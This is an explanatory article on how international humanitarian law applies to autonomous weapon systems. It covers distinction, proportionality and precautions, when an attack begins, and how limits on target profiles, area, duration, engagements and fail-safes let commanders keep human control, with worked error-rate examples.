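# Human control over autonomous weapon systems through weapon parameters, the environment of use and human–machine interaction

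## What an autonomous weapon is and what the law asks of a commander

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Landmines are an old, crude example. Newer ones include the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, the active protection systems that shield armoured vehicles from rockets, and some loitering munitions, small armed aircraft that circle over an area until they find something to attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, binds the people who use these weapons just as it binds people who use rifles or artillery. Compliance is harder, however, because users of autonomous weapons know much less about what the weapons will hit when they activate them.

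### A definition by function

States have not agreed on a definition, and the official wordings under negotiation differ in their details. The definition above follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and works to protect people in war. The weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon then compares those readings with a target profile, a generalised description of a type of target in terms that sensors can register, such as the infrared signature, speed and direction of a certain kind of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The vehicle or the victim therefore sets off the weapon, not the user, as ICRC policy adviser Neil Davison writes in *What you need to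 know about autonomous weapons*.

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A mine has none and still fits the definition. A drone that uses machine learning falls outside it if a person chooses each target, and so does software that only suggests targets to human staff. Diplomats often speak of "lethal" autonomous weapons, but Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) leave out the adjective. They argue that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, and that it can do serious harm without killing anyone.

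An autonomous weapon differs from an ordinary guided missile in that its user does not choose the specific target. Suppose a gunner sees an enemy tank at a crossroads and fires a missile at it. The missile may steer itself, follow the tank if it drives off, or miss, but the gunner chose that tank at that place and time, and could check what was around it before firing. Suppose instead that the gunner's unit releases a loitering munition over forty square kilometres of farmland for two hours, set to attack whatever matches the profile of that type of tank. On release, the unit knows the profile, the area, the time limit and the size of the warhead. It does not know which tank the munition will strike, or whether the object that triggers it will be a tank at all. It also does not know exactly where or when the explosion will happen, or who will be nearby.

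Armed forces have reasons to accept this. A weapon that needs no further instructions keeps working when the radio link is down. It can also react faster than a person, which matters a great deal when a missile is seconds away from a ship.

### The four rules

The main rules on targeting are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also counts them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Most of them apply to an "attack", which Article 49(1) defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A weapon that only defends is therefore no exception. (Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation or only when the weapon picks out a target.)

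The basic rule of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A warship meets the first condition by its nature. A civilian van that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front meets it only while the army is using it that way. If the van has been returned to its owner and is delivering bread, a strike on it is an attack on a civilian object.

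The status of people can change even faster. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Once a soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to defend themselves, they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and nobody may attack them. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian, and Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally in civilian use, such as houses and schools.

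Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, and an attacker can violate it without intending to hit civilians. It covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, and attacks with a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. In an ICRC example that closely fits autonomous weapons, a commander activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles are likely to trigger it too. The ICRC considers it equally unlawful to activate the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it, and compares this to firing blind. The weapon itself may be lawful in both cases. Article 51(4) applies to the particular use of a weapon, while a separate rule of customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

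Even a strike on a proper military objective can be illegal. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying one parked army truck would hardly justify bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it, though the same truck on an empty road would raise no such problem. The rule therefore allows some civilian harm. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, including foreseeable indirect harm, so the actual outcome does not by itself determine whether the attack was legal. There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so the comparison is a matter of judgement.

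Article 57, on precautions in attack, adds positive duties to these prohibitions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack they expect to be disproportionate. These duties continue after the order is given. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. For example, an officer who has approved a strike on a small ammunition store and then sees a full school bus stop next to it must suspend the strike. Article 57 also calls for advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it.

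What that article requires depends on what is "feasible". A gunner with a clear view of the crossroads can verify a good deal by looking, but a unit that has sent a munition out of sight for two hours depends on what it checked beforehand and on any means it kept of watching and recalling the weapon.

### Who has to obey them

The verification duty in Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The next sub-paragraph, on cancelling and suspending attacks, does not specify who must act, so it could apply to both the soldier at the controls and the officer who gave the order. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read the precautions as binding on everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, and call them all "users" of the weapon. The commander is then the user who decides on the attack, and the operator is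 the user at the controls.

In practice, several people may share the decisions about an attack. One officer might set the search area and the type of target, a second might approve the mission, and an operator might launch the weapon and watch a screen. Engineers and procurement staff will have shaped the weapon years earlier, when armed forces can build in safeguards. But Boulanin and colleagues hold that nothing done in design or testing can replace the users' judgement about the specific attack, because the law requires an assessment of that attack's target, surroundings and military advantage.

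People, not machines, owe these duties. The ICRC points out that even states and armed groups are abstractions, so IHL works only through human decisions. A person always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon, although people who favour these weapons sometimes describe the weapon itself as making a "decision". Software can measure, count and compare, but under the ICRC's reading of the law, a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and answer for that determination afterwards.

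### Three kinds of control

The unit with the loitering munition thus owes everything that the gunner with the missile owes, and has less to go on. Most proposals for dealing with this go under the name of human control, a phrase that for years meant different things to different governments. In June 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, and the ICRC brought experts together in Stockholm for two days to work out what such control consists of in practice. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the two organisations published in June 2020, came out of that workshop. It sorts the available measures into three kinds:

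- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use limit what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect, and include fail-safes that stop it when it malfunctions or leaves its set limits.
- Controls on the environment of use confine the weapon to places where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out of the area while it is active.
- Controls through human–machine interaction allow a person to supervise the weapon in operation and to veto, override or stop what it does.

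Some workshop participants thought that better technology might one day overcome the legal difficulties, so that users would need less control during an attack. Others held that IHL requires human judgement however sophisticated the weapon becomes. According to Boulanin and colleagues, both groups accepted the three kinds of measure as the minimum to expect of users. However, they present the report as their own views, not as a consensus of the participants.

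Armed forces had used all three measures on existing weapons for decades, and the report drew its scheme partly from that practice. Crews of air-defence systems restrict the types of target and the conditions in which the system may fire by itself. Armies fence minefields and put up warning signs, and navies and air forces warn civilian ships and aircraft away from areas where an autonomous defence is active. The crew of a vehicle with an active protection system can switch it off when the surroundings make it dangerous to use.

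According to the ICRC's more recent wording, almost all existing autonomous weapons have a supervisor who can intervene, and most are used only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. The report overstates this when it describes all such weapons as operating under direct human supervision, since the same pages treat landmines as autonomous weapons and acknowledge that nobody can supervise a landmine. Mines are the main exception. Fences and signs did not protect civilians from them well enough, and in 1997 states adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. This history shows that armed forces know how to apply these controls, but that a control can be in place and still fail. The ICRC adds that the existing limits are under pressure as militaries take an interest in swarms, wider sets of targets and offensive uses.

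The scheme caught on quickly. In 2022, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), described the three kinds of control as "now widely considered to impose practical limits" on autonomous weapons. This leaves open whether the law already requires such limits.

The debate Puscas described takes place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols ban or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group affirmed eleven guiding principles, including one that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on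 the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The chair's summary of the group's 2020 discussions listed constraints on the weapon, on its use and surroundings, and on the interaction between human and weapon, in terms close to those of the SIPRI and ICRC report.

CCW members decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a text that most others support. The news outlet Anews reported that, at the treaty's review conference in November 2026, members gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

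## Why a commander's judgement is harder when the weapon picks the target

A commander who sends a patrol to hunt enemy tanks does not know which tank it will find, but the soldiers can check what they have found before they fire, and the law binds them too. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) notes that the British military manual extends responsibility for precautions down to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". If the commander sends a loitering munition instead, there may be nobody at the scene to check the target before the strike. People elsewhere then have to make the legal judgement, based largely on what they knew before the launch.

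Boulanin and colleagues identify three resulting difficulties, which they call numbers, context and predictability. The three overlap, and a single strike can involve all of them.

### Legal judgements and sensor readings

An autonomous weapon works by comparing measured values with stored ones, while much of the law calls for evaluation. The clearest example is proportionality, which has no formula. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but according to Boulanin and colleagues, many experts believe such an estimate can support the commander's assessment but not replace it.

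The gap is wider for some targets than for others. Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radar emissions and compares them with a library of known air-defence radars. The signal that triggers the strike is very nearly what makes the target military. Sari contrasts this with a weapon that uses a camera to recognise vehicles by learned visual features. Those features are only a proxy for what matters legally, so the result depends on how closely they correspond to it.

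Surrender is about the hardest case for a weapon whose target profile describes an armed person. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban such weapons, and says that armed forces currently use autonomous weapons against objects. It warns that, in sensor data, a soldier bending down, laying a rifle on the ground and raising both hands could look much like a soldier shouldering a weapon to fire. There is no agreed gesture of surrender to program, either. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers can also be hard to recognise, because they may lie still, wave incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy to get medical help.

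Someone on the spot would interpret a possible gesture of surrender in context, such as whether the shooting has stopped and whether the rest of the unit has given up. People get this wrong too. But a programmer who picks one signal in advance, say the white flag, protects only the soldiers who use it. Restricting the weapon to tanks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a tank crew can also surrender.

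### Changes after activation

The "context" difficulty would remain even if the target profile were perfect on the day. A farmhouse where enemy troops are sleeping is a military objective while they use it. At six in the morning, a commander activates a weapon that will recognise the house by its outline and strike at some point during the day. The troops leave at nine, and the family that owns the house returns at noon. The outline has not changed, so the weapon strikes a civilian home without any malfunction. The commander's judgement was correct at six, but an object has to be a military objective when it is struck.

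Boulanin and colleagues point out that circumstances can change between programming and activation, and again between activation and the strike. The second interval can last from hours to months. Throughout it, the user relies on assumptions, and the attack is lawful only if relying on them remains reasonable. Some assumptions are likely to stay true for longer than others. A warship is unlikely to stop being a military objective within a week, but a bridge may be one only while enemy forces are about to cross it.

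Even with a warship or a radar, a commander's assessment of military advantage can become outdated. The ICRC notes that the advantage of destroying identical objects varies as the wider fighting develops. Destroying the first radar in a working air-defence network may offer a considerable advantage. Once the network has collapsed, destroying an identical radar may offer so little that civilian harm which would have been proportionate earlier is now excessive.

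Ordinary weapons can also have this problem. For example, a civilian may step into view while a guided missile is in the air. The ICRC claims only that such problems either do not arise with ordinary weapons or do not arise to the same degree. A gunner who fires at one tank at one crossroads makes a few assumptions that have to hold for seconds, while the user of a loitering munition makes assumptions about a whole area that have to hold for as long as the munition is searching it.

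### Foreseeing effects in order to limit them

Users must limit the effects of their weapons, and they can limit only what they can foresee. This "predictability" difficulty can arise even when the software is reliable. Boulanin and colleagues apply it to weapons that follow fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y". An engineer may know exactly what such a weapon will do when x happens, but the user still does not know when and where x will happen, or who will be there.

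In the earlier example, a munition searches forty square kilometres of farmland for a type of tank. One such tank is parked in an orchard that is otherwise empty at launch. An hour later, forty people fleeing a nearby village stop to rest under the trees. The munition finds the tank, correctly matches it to the target type and strikes. It has hit a military objective, but the civilian deaths may be far out of proportion to the value of one tank.

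Whether the launch was lawful depends on what the user should have expected. The ICRC holds that users must account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. If there was fighting around the village and the road out of it ran past the orchard, people on that road were foreseeable. If nobody could have expected them, the launch may have been lawful, and the people in the orchard then depend on the duty to suspend an attack. That duty helps them only if somebody is watching the area and can still call off the munition.

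How well test results predict what a weapon will hit also depends on its surroundings. In a hypothetical example, a target profile matches 99 per cent of tanks and mistakenly matches 1 per cent of tractors. In an area with ten tanks and ten tractors, about 99 in 100 matches will be tanks. If the same weapon is used in a district with ten tanks and a thousand tractors at harvest time, about half of its matches will be tractors. A user who knows only the weapon's test scores therefore does not know what it is likely to hit.

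Some designs add uncertainty. Boulanin and colleagues single out weapons that use machine learning to keep adapting how they select targets after activation, which critics have called "unpredictable by design". The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful everywhere. The enemy can also add uncertainty by using decoys, jamming or smoke to alter what the sensors register, so a user has to understand how the weapon will respond to deception as well as to bad weather or darkness.

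### When an attack begins and ends

Most of the targeting rules apply to an "attack", so when an attack begins largely determines when the user must have completed the assessment and how recent the information behind it must be. When it ends also matters, because the duty to cancel or suspend lasts only as long as the attack does. The timing is hardly ever in question with a rifle, but when a weapon may wait for days between activation and strike, what the commander has to do depends on when the attack is considered to begin and end.

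Boulanin and colleagues hold that the attack begins when the weapon is activated. From that moment, any person or object in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. They borrow the idea from the law on mines. In a 1982 survey by the International Society of Military Law and the Law of War, members generally felt that an attack exists whenever a laid mine directly endangers someone.

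The ICRC also holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. It adds that people must make the assessment, and must do so before activation because nobody intervenes in the targeting afterwards. The ICRC counts each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack. If a munition strikes three vehicles in an afternoon, those are three attacks, all of which began when it was activated.

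On the rival view, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a particular person or object. Boulanin and colleagues reply that an act can be an attack even if its consequences never materialise, so an attack can begin before a specific victim comes into view. Sari treats the starting point as unsettled, but Sari's analysis gives some support to the later one. The treaty requires planners to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as the actual objects rather than the class they belong to. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry. Because there is no particular object to verify when the weapon is activated, Sari concludes that users cannot complete the verification then, nor the proportionality assessment that depends on it.

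This is a strong objection to the ICRC's timetable. The ICRC can meet it only by asking whether everything that could trigger the weapon in this area and period will be a military objective, which is a much larger question than whether one particular object is. A commander may be able to answer it for a narrow target profile in an empty stretch of sea. Elsewhere the answer quickly becomes guesswork, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area and duration.

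The later starting point has a different weakness, because there may be no person involved who can make an assessment when the weapon selects its target. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person, which slows the attack. The weapon can make the assessment itself, if one believes that software can do this and that the law permits it. Or the designers can program it to stop the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful. Sari also cites the lawyer Jonathan Kwik, who thinks much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons are lawful comes from different readings of "attack". On the narrowest reading, every firing is a separate attack, and Kwik thinks this would essentially rule the weapons out.

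### Ten minutes and ten days

The practical difference between the two views depends on how long the weapon searches. If the tank-hunting munition has a limit of ten minutes, a careful commander would do much the same things under either view. If the attack begins at activation, the commander has to assess an area for the next ten minutes, perhaps with drone footage from the last quarter of an hour. Not much is likely to change in that time, and one operator can watch throughout. If the attack begins at detection, the commander's information is at most ten minutes older than it was at activation.

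Suppose a longer-lasting version can search for ten days. If the attack begins at activation, the commander must judge on the first day that every match over the next ten days will be a lawful target and that no strike will cause excessive harm. During that time, farmers will bring in crops, refugees may come through, and soldiers may surrender. It is hard to see how a commander could honestly make that judgement about inhabited farmland. Somebody would also have to be ready throughout the ten days to call off the attack.

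If the attack begins at detection, a tank that the munition finds on the seventh day need not be assessed until then. Whoever makes the assessment can use information from that day, which is an advantage. But nobody can make it if the radio link is down, and there are only seconds in which to suspend the attack. A commander might also argue that the launch on the first day was not yet an attack and so required no verification. The launch would still come under the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which covers all military operations, but that duty is much less specific.

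The activation view therefore makes long searches hard to justify at the outset, while the detection view relies on someone, or something, being able to make a proper assessment just before the strike. Neither view sets a maximum search time. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac say states still have to decide how far in advance users may make the required evaluations. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari cites, is stricter than most and accepts a proportionality assessment made at the planning stage only for weapons that cannot loiter and that carry out pre-planned missions. By that standard, even ten minutes of searching would be suspect.

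The Harpy's search time of about two and a half hours falls between those of the two examples. Its attack stops automatically if the radar stops emitting, but the weapon cannot detect from the radar signal whether anyone has approached the radar in the meantime.

Proportionality also depends on when an attack ends. If commanders could treat ten days of strikes as one attack, they would weigh the harm from a single bad strike against everything the weapon achieved in that time, and the harm might look small. The ICRC therefore insists that an attack, even taken as a whole, is a finite event with defined limits. Strikes on several radars can count together if the aim is to bring down one air-defence system, but unconnected strikes must each be justified separately.

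### A standard in two parts

Boulanin and colleagues combine these demands into a general requirement for human control that covers ethics and military effectiveness as well as law. Users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the specific environment where they use it. They must also exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack, which means having effective influence over how the weapon functions during it.

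A commander has to both predict what the weapon will do and judge the particular attack, and it is possible to do one without the other. A conscientious commander may think hard about an attack and still not know what the weapon will do in an area with a thousand tractors. Another may have a thoroughly predictable weapon but approve its use from a standing template, without considering the specific target or village. The effects of that second attack might be acceptable, but nobody would have judged that it should take place.

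"Reasonable certainty" is the vaguer half. Boulanin and colleagues attach no probability to it, and the ICRC's later phrase, a "reasonable degree of certainty", is no more precise. National practice does not fill the gap. Sari finds that states require quite different levels of confidence before an attacker may treat a target as military:

- Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful.
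- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- The United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial.
- The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which mere speculation cannot support.

Even the French and Spanish wording does not fit exactly, because it concerns whether an identified person or object is a military objective. Boulanin and colleagues use the phrase for the effects of a weapon whose target is still unknown, including harm to bystanders. Sari thinks it is wrong to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake. That is sensible as legal theory, but it leaves a commander to work out how much certainty is required in each case.

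It is also unclear whether the certainty applies to each strike or to all of them together. Suppose each strike has a 99 per cent chance of hitting a proper target, and errors are independent. Many commanders would call that reasonable certainty for a single munition. But if a hundred munitions each make one strike, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one hits something else. The ICRC asks users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Read literally, that would require close to complete certainty about all hundred. Yet the ICRC also accepts a reasonable degree of certainty in predicting effects, and does not explain how to reconcile the two when there are many strikes.

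### Control over the weapon and control over the consequences

For Boulanin and colleagues, human control requires users to control both the use of the weapon in a specific attack and the consequences of that attack. Those consequences come mostly from the interaction between the weapon and its surroundings, so being able to direct the weapon and stop it gives users only partial control over them.

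The munition over the orchard might have operated within every setting, stayed inside its search area and had a working recall function. Its users would then have had a good deal of control over the weapon, but little control over the effects of the strike if they could not see the people under the trees. A navy, by contrast, may have almost no control over a weapon after launch because it has no radio link and cannot be recalled. If the navy activates that weapon for ten minutes in waters it has reliably cleared of civilian ships, it can still be fairly sure of the consequences for civilians.

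This view of control has some appeal for opponents of broad bans. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the law should focus on when commanders must take greater care rather than on the technology itself, and that the principle of distinction cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons. The ICRC, by contrast, wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Under both positions, though, the lawfulness of many uses depends on where, when and against what a commander activates the weapon.

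## Control over the weapon's parameters

Controls on an autonomous weapon's parameters of use determine what it may attack, where, for how long, how often and with what effect. They also include fail-safes. A commander cannot specify which individual tank the weapon will strike, but can restrict it to one type of tank, in one valley, for the next twenty minutes, with a small warhead. Commanders can judge every possible strike in advance only if there are few enough to think through, and these settings are the most direct way to reduce the number.

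Different people choose these settings at different times. In Boulanin and colleagues' scheme, engineers restrict the target type and profile at the design stage, and build in fail-safes and the means of limiting area and time. Planners and operators then choose the limits for a particular attack. They depend on the engineers' work, since an operator cannot set a time limit on a weapon that has no timer. The table extends this division to eight settings. Most of them help with several legal duties, and the last column lists the main duties for each.

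| Setting | Who sets it | What becomes less uncertain | Main legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Engineers fix the options; planners choose among them | What kind of object the weapon may strike | Distinction |
| Breadth of the target profile | Engineers; sometimes planners, from approved profiles | Which other objects could trigger a strike | Verifying targets; avoiding indiscriminate attacks |
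| Area | Planners and operators | Where a strike can happen and who may be nearby | Distinction; proportionality |
| Duration | Planners and operators | How much can change before a strike | Verifying targets; proportionality |
| Number of engagements | Planners, up to the number of munitions on board | How often an error can repeat | Limiting effects; proportionality |
| Munition effects | Engineers; planners who choose the warhead | How far the harm spreads | Proportionality; choice of weapons |
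| No-strike list | Planning staff, from maps and intelligence | Whether the weapon may strike known protected places | Distinction; special protection |
| Fail-safes | Engineers build them; users set the limits that trigger them | What happens after a fault or a breach of the limits | Limiting effects |

### Target types and target profiles

A target type is a human category, such as "enemy tank", and the target profile used to represent it rarely covers exactly the same objects. *Target profiles* (2019), by the British non-profit organisation Article 36, illustrates this with landmines. (The organisation shares its name with a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons.) A common anti-personnel mine explodes when more than 10 kilograms presses on it. Its designers intended it for enemy soldiers, but farmers, children, sheep and cars also fit the profile. An anti-vehicle mine might require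 more than 150 kilograms, which excludes nearly everyone on foot but still includes a bus.

A narrower target profile matches fewer unintended objects. A weapon programmed with the sounds of individual enemy ships, for instance, may match almost nothing else. But a narrow profile suits few missions, and it misses real targets when their sensor readings differ from the stored ones, as when a damaged propeller changes the sound of a ship. A broad profile misses fewer targets, but its users need much stricter limits on where they activate the weapon.

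According to Article 36, commanders do not need to know the exact sensor values, but they do need to know which objects will trigger the weapon. They depend on the weapon's testers for this information. If a weapon responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general, but the testers try it only on armoured vehicles, they might tell a commander in good faith that it attacks armoured vehicles. The commander would not know that delivery vans could also trigger it, and so could not properly assess distinction or proportionality.

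Humans therefore always play some part in target selection. As Sari points out, operators choose a category in advance, and the system finds a member of it. The commander's part in the selection is limited by how well the profile matches that category.

### Military objectives by nature

Commanders who activate an autonomous weapon have to assume that whatever matches its target profile will be a military objective at the moment of the strike. Boulanin and colleagues think this assumption can be reasonable for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, if users are reasonably certain that the target's nature will not change while the weapon is operating.

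The legal status of such objects is fairly stable. An incoming missile, for example, will not switch to civilian use before it lands. Such objects also tend to look, sound or move differently from civilian ones. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it.

Neither advantage applies to trucks. If enemy soldiers drive ordinary utility trucks, a profile that matches those trucks will also match similar ones carrying families away from the fighting. Even a truck that soldiers are using may be back in civilian use by the time of the strike. An army that programs a weapon to attack ordinary trucks in effect reverses the presumption of civilian status for every truck in the area.

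Bridges are easy to recognise, and planners can program their exact locations into the weapon. But a bridge may be a military objective only because enemy forces intend to cross it, and no standard set of sensor readings indicates that intention. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a commander's assumption about a bridge could not remain valid throughout the weapon's operation unless users also controlled the surroundings in real time.

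People are the hardest case because a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains protection from attack within seconds. Article 36 also warns that armies might use traits such as age or sex as a proxy for combatant status. It cites the suggestion that US drone strike assessments could assume men of military age to be combatants. An army that uses age and sex this way when it counts the dead might also use them in a target profile.

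Restricting a weapon to objects that are military by nature removes the part of the commander's assumption most likely to change, and it matches how armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons today. A strike can still be unlawful, because a decommissioned tank outside a museum may fit the profile of a working one, the military advantage of destroying a working tank varies, and civilians may be standing next to it. Earlier drafts of the CCW text included the restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restore it.

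### Area, duration, engagements and effects

Planners can program the boundaries of the search area, or they can fix the weapon in place, as navies do with the guns that defend their ships. Limits on area and duration work together. The longer a mobile weapon searches, the more objects it encounters, and each one is another chance for the target profile to match something nobody intended to attack. The commander's information also gets older as the search continues.

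A cap on the number of engagements limits how many times a weapon can repeat an error. If local ambulances have the same heat pattern as an enemy vehicle, a munition with one warhead can make this mistake only once, while an armed drone with eight missiles could make it eight times before anybody noticed. A commander might therefore require a fresh activation after every strike, even if the weapon has munitions left. Such caps have some precedent. Article 36 notes that existing rules on weapons with sensor-fused submunitions (small munitions that use sensors to find vehicles) limit both the number of submunitions and their active life.

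The choice of warhead affects how many people the explosion hurts, though not the chance of hitting the wrong object. A charge that pierces armour and throws few fragments endangers fewer bystanders than a large blast warhead. This matters for proportionality and for the duty to choose weapons that minimize civilian harm. For either assessment, the user has to know the type and number of munitions the weapon can deliver in an attack.

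### An illustration with numbers

A simple formula extends the earlier example of tanks and tractors and shows how much the limits on area and duration can matter. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose there are M real targets and N civilian objects in the area. The weapon matches each real target with probability s and wrongly matches each civilian object with probability q. On average, it will strike Ms real targets and Nq civilian objects, so the share of correct engagements is

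Ms / (Ms + Nq)

An autonomous weapon might have a 90 per cent chance of correctly matching a tank and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly matching a civilian vehicle. If it encounters five enemy tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it will on average strike 4.5 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles, so 69 per cent of its engagements will be correct. If planners cut the area and duration so that it encounters the same five tanks but only 20 civilian vehicles, it will on average strike 0.2 civilian vehicles, and the share of correct engagements will rise to 96 per cent with the same sensors and software.

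The calculation assumes that the weapon examines every object once, strikes everything it matches and does not run out of munitions. It also assumes that the error rates are the same for every vehicle, and that all five tanks are still inside the smaller area. This last assumption matters because planners who halve the area at random can expect to exclude half the tanks along with half the civilian vehicles, which leaves the share at 69 per cent. Shrinking the area helps only if the planners have some information about where the tanks or the civilians are.

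A long search can reduce the share of correct engagements by more than the basic formula implies, because the weapon may examine the same vehicle many times. Suppose it examines each of the original 205 vehicles up to ten times, with the same independent chance of a match each time. It will almost certainly find all five tanks, but it will also match about 19 of the 200 civilian vehicles, so only 21 per cent of its engagements will be correct. Real errors are probably not independent, because a tractor that does not match on the first pass may well not match on the tenth. The true drop would therefore be smaller, but it would still be a reason to keep the search short.

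Article 36 points out that if a weapon can strike only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

A commander can use such figures to help estimate civilian harm, but they do not determine whether an attack is proportionate. The formula counts an empty tractor and a full minibus alike, and leaves out people standing near the tanks that the weapon correctly strikes. It also leaves out how much destroying those tanks would help the attacker that day.

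The law does not set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk either. Even under the tighter limits, the weapon has an 18 per cent chance of striking at least one civilian vehicle, compared with 87 per cent under the looser ones. A commander who expects civilian vehicles to trigger strikes may be launching an indiscriminate attack, and a large military advantage would not make such an attack lawful.

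### Unfamiliar conditions

The match rates in such a calculation come from tests, so they are reliable only if the battlefield resembles the test conditions. According to the ICRC, the profile may fail to capture what makes the target military, the sensor may miss necessary information, the software may malfunction, or the munition may land in the wrong place. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because enemies try to hack or deceive them and partly because they can interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways.

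The ICRC gives no measurements for these problems or for the effects of darkness, weather and enemy deception, but the illustration shows how much they might matter. Suppose that smoke and fog reduce the chance of matching a tank from 90 to 60 per cent and raise the chance of wrongly matching a civilian vehicle from 1 to 5 per cent. The share of correct engagements then falls from 69 to 23 per cent with 200 civilian vehicles in the area, and from 96 to 75 per cent with 20. Tight limits on area and duration therefore also partly protect against a sensor that performs worse than expected, although 75 per cent is still a poor result.

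Software that learned to recognise targets from examples is harder to test. Article 36 points out that it may wrongly match objects in which a person would see no resemblance to the target. Testers therefore cannot rely on trying only things that look like tanks to them. Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and environment, so weapons may increasingly operate in conditions unlike those of their tests. One sensible response is to limit use to the tested conditions. If the trials took place only in daylight and clear weather, for example, a commander could refuse to activate the weapon at night or in fog.

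### No-strike lists and fail-safes

Planners can also mark places that the weapon may not attack, such as schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. Such a no-strike list works for fixed, mapped sites, but it does not protect a clinic that has just opened in a church hall, and it may fail if the navigation system miscalculates the weapon's position.

A map of places to avoid cannot protect ambulances, because they move. Some participants in the international debate have suggested programming weapons with profiles of protected objects as well as targets, so that a weapon would strike a vehicle unless it also detected, say, an ambulance nearby. Article 36 objects that this shifts the burden of proof onto civilians, who would have to display something that the sensor recognises. Soldiers might also misuse the red cross emblem if they knew that it stopped certain weapons.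 The weapon can also fail to recognise a real ambulance from its profile, just as it can with a tank.

These are good objections to relying on such profiles, but they are weaker against using them as an extra safeguard on a weapon whose target profile is already narrow, because the extra profile can then only prevent strikes. However, planners may come to assume that anything the weapon does not recognise as protected is a legitimate target.

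A fail-safe might make a weapon stop, self-destruct or return to a particular area when it reaches its time limit, crosses a set boundary or malfunctions. Engineers build these functions in, and users calibrate them before launch. They matter most when the radio link is down and nobody can deactivate the weapon remotely.

But a fail-safe responds only to faults and breached limits, so it would not have helped the refugees resting near the tank in the orchard. The response can also be dangerous. A munition that self-destructs at the edge of its search area may do so over a village, so planners have to consider where it will be when its time limit expires.

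### Time limits in the law on mines

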